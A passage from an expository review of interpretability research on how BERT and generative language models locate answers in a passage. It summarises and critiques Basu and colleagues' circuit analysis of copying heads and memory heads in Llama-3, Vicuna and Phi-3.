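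They tested their decoders only on multiple-choice questions, so decoders and encoders can't be compared fairly on the other tasks. None of the 13 datasets involves marking an answer in a passage, and neither do the datasets used by Odonnat and colleagues or Tikhomirova and Wulff. These results help show where general information is readable, but they can't show whether another transformer finds answers the way BERT does.

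### How generative models copy an answer

The most relevant evidence on that question comes from interventions on the components of decoders. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, which generate the answer instead of marking it in the passage. They looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward steps responsible for one behaviour.

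A model may know the answer without reading the passage, so the researchers had to separate copying from memory. They took 1,000 factual questions, had a larger Llama model write a passage for each, and replaced the answer with a similar but false one. For example, a passage might place the Space Needle in New York. If the model answers "New York", it must have taken the answer from the passage. In a second set, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model would answer "Seattle" from memory.

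They then tested each component as follows.

1. Run the model on the question and the altered passage.
2. Run it again with the subject and answer replaced by unrelated ones, such as Big Sur and California, so that the original answer becomes improbable.
3. Copy one component's output at the last token from the second run into the first. The last token is where the model predicts the next word.
4. Reset all later components to their values from the first run, so that only the direct effect on the prediction remains.
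5. Measure how improbable the original answer $a_i$ has become.

Averaged over the set *D*, the score of component *g* is

$$\mathrm{score}(g) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \left(1 - P_{g}(a_i)\right)$$

where $P_g$ is the probability after the change to *g*. They sorted the components by score and added them to the circuit, highest first, until changing them all together passed a threshold. The formula doesn't subtract the model's initial doubt. If the model gave the answer a probability of only 0.7 to begin with, a component with no effect would still score 0.3.

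Four or five attention layers, or about ten individual heads, were enough to bring the score above 0.95 when the answer was copied from the passage. Answering from memory took more than 15 layers or 30 heads, and feed-forward steps mattered more. A few heads in the copying circuit gave most of their attention to the answer's tokens in the passage, while others attended to the answer but spread their attention more widely. In Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, some of the most sharply focused heads also gave a little attention to the first token, which is similar to the odd first token in GPT-2.

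The lists contain 14 copying heads for each model, and all 42 are in the upper half of the network, in blocks 17 to 32 (numbered 16 to 31 in the lists). This agrees with the late position of answer extraction in BERT, but the method favours such a result because it identifies heads by their direct effects on the output, and a head in an early block may act mainly through later blocks. Basu and colleagues searched for components that act on the circuit in Llama-3-8B and found a set with a score of 0.71, but they left its function to future work.

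### Testing the circuit

A random set of components gave the answer a probability of only 0.045 to 0.081, depending on the model. That is a weak test, since most random selections from a network would perform badly. The circuit's effect on other data is more convincing. Basu and colleagues tested the models on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and NQ-Swap, a dataset with altered answers. Cutting the circuit's direct connections to the output reduced accuracy more than cutting those of a random circuit.

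They also tried to switch the models from memory to copying. In the set that elicits answers from memory, they multiplied the highest attention value on the passage by 10, before the softmax, in the top three attention layers of the copying circuit. The models then took 92% of their answers from the passage. Switching off the main feed-forward steps of the memory circuit instead gave a share of 68%. In the published examples from this set, there is a dash where the answer should be. The 92% result therefore shows that the heads can make a model copy what they attend to, even if it makes no sense as an answer.

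Basu and colleagues present copying and memory as separate circuits with little overlap, but 13 of the 42 copying heads they list also appear in their list of memory heads. When a model answered from memory, the sharpest copying head still attended strongly to the place in the passage where the answer should have been, so attention to the right place doesn't prove that the model used what was there.

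### Two ways to find "detention"

BERT and these decoders differ in where they have to match the question to the answer. BERT's span head uses the same vector *S* for every question, so the blocks below it have to do the matching. A copying head in a decoder computes $q_{\mathrm{last}} \cdot k_i$, where the query comes from the last token and changes with the question, so the head itself can do the matching. It then moves the content of *detention* to the end of the prompt.

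If a model's tokens can attend only to earlier tokens and the passage comes before the question, as in many prompts, the passage's hidden states can't depend on the question. At every layer, the first *detention* has the same hidden state whether the question asks about punishments or about countries. Van Aken and colleagues' last two phases, in which the model matches the passage with the question and the answer moves away from the other tokens, therefore cannot happen in the passage's hidden states. A probe trained to recognise the answer from those states could learn only which words tend to be answers, even if the model answered every question correctly. A probe on the last token might succeed, because that token can draw on both the passage and the question.

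In both accounts, a model has to find the relevant place in the passage before it can produce the answer, and the decoders give a rough idea of how deep in the network this happens. One of the sharp heads in Llama-3-8B is in block 18 of 32, and it computes its keys from the output of block 17. By the middle of the network, the answer's hidden state must therefore contain enough for a suitable query to match it. Van Aken and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT-base matches the question with the supporting fact in layers 7 to 9 of 12, which is only slightly deeper in relative terms.

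Both kinds of model are also harder to interpret when a question needs several facts. BERT-large often failed to identify the supporting facts in HotpotQA. Basu and colleagues used the sharpest copying head to locate the source of each answer, and its F1 score fell from 0.57 on one-step questions to 0.47 on two-step questions in Vicuna, and from 0.59 to 0.51 in Llama-3-8B. The head attends to the words that the model is about to copy, but an earlier fact that led to them may be in a different sentence.
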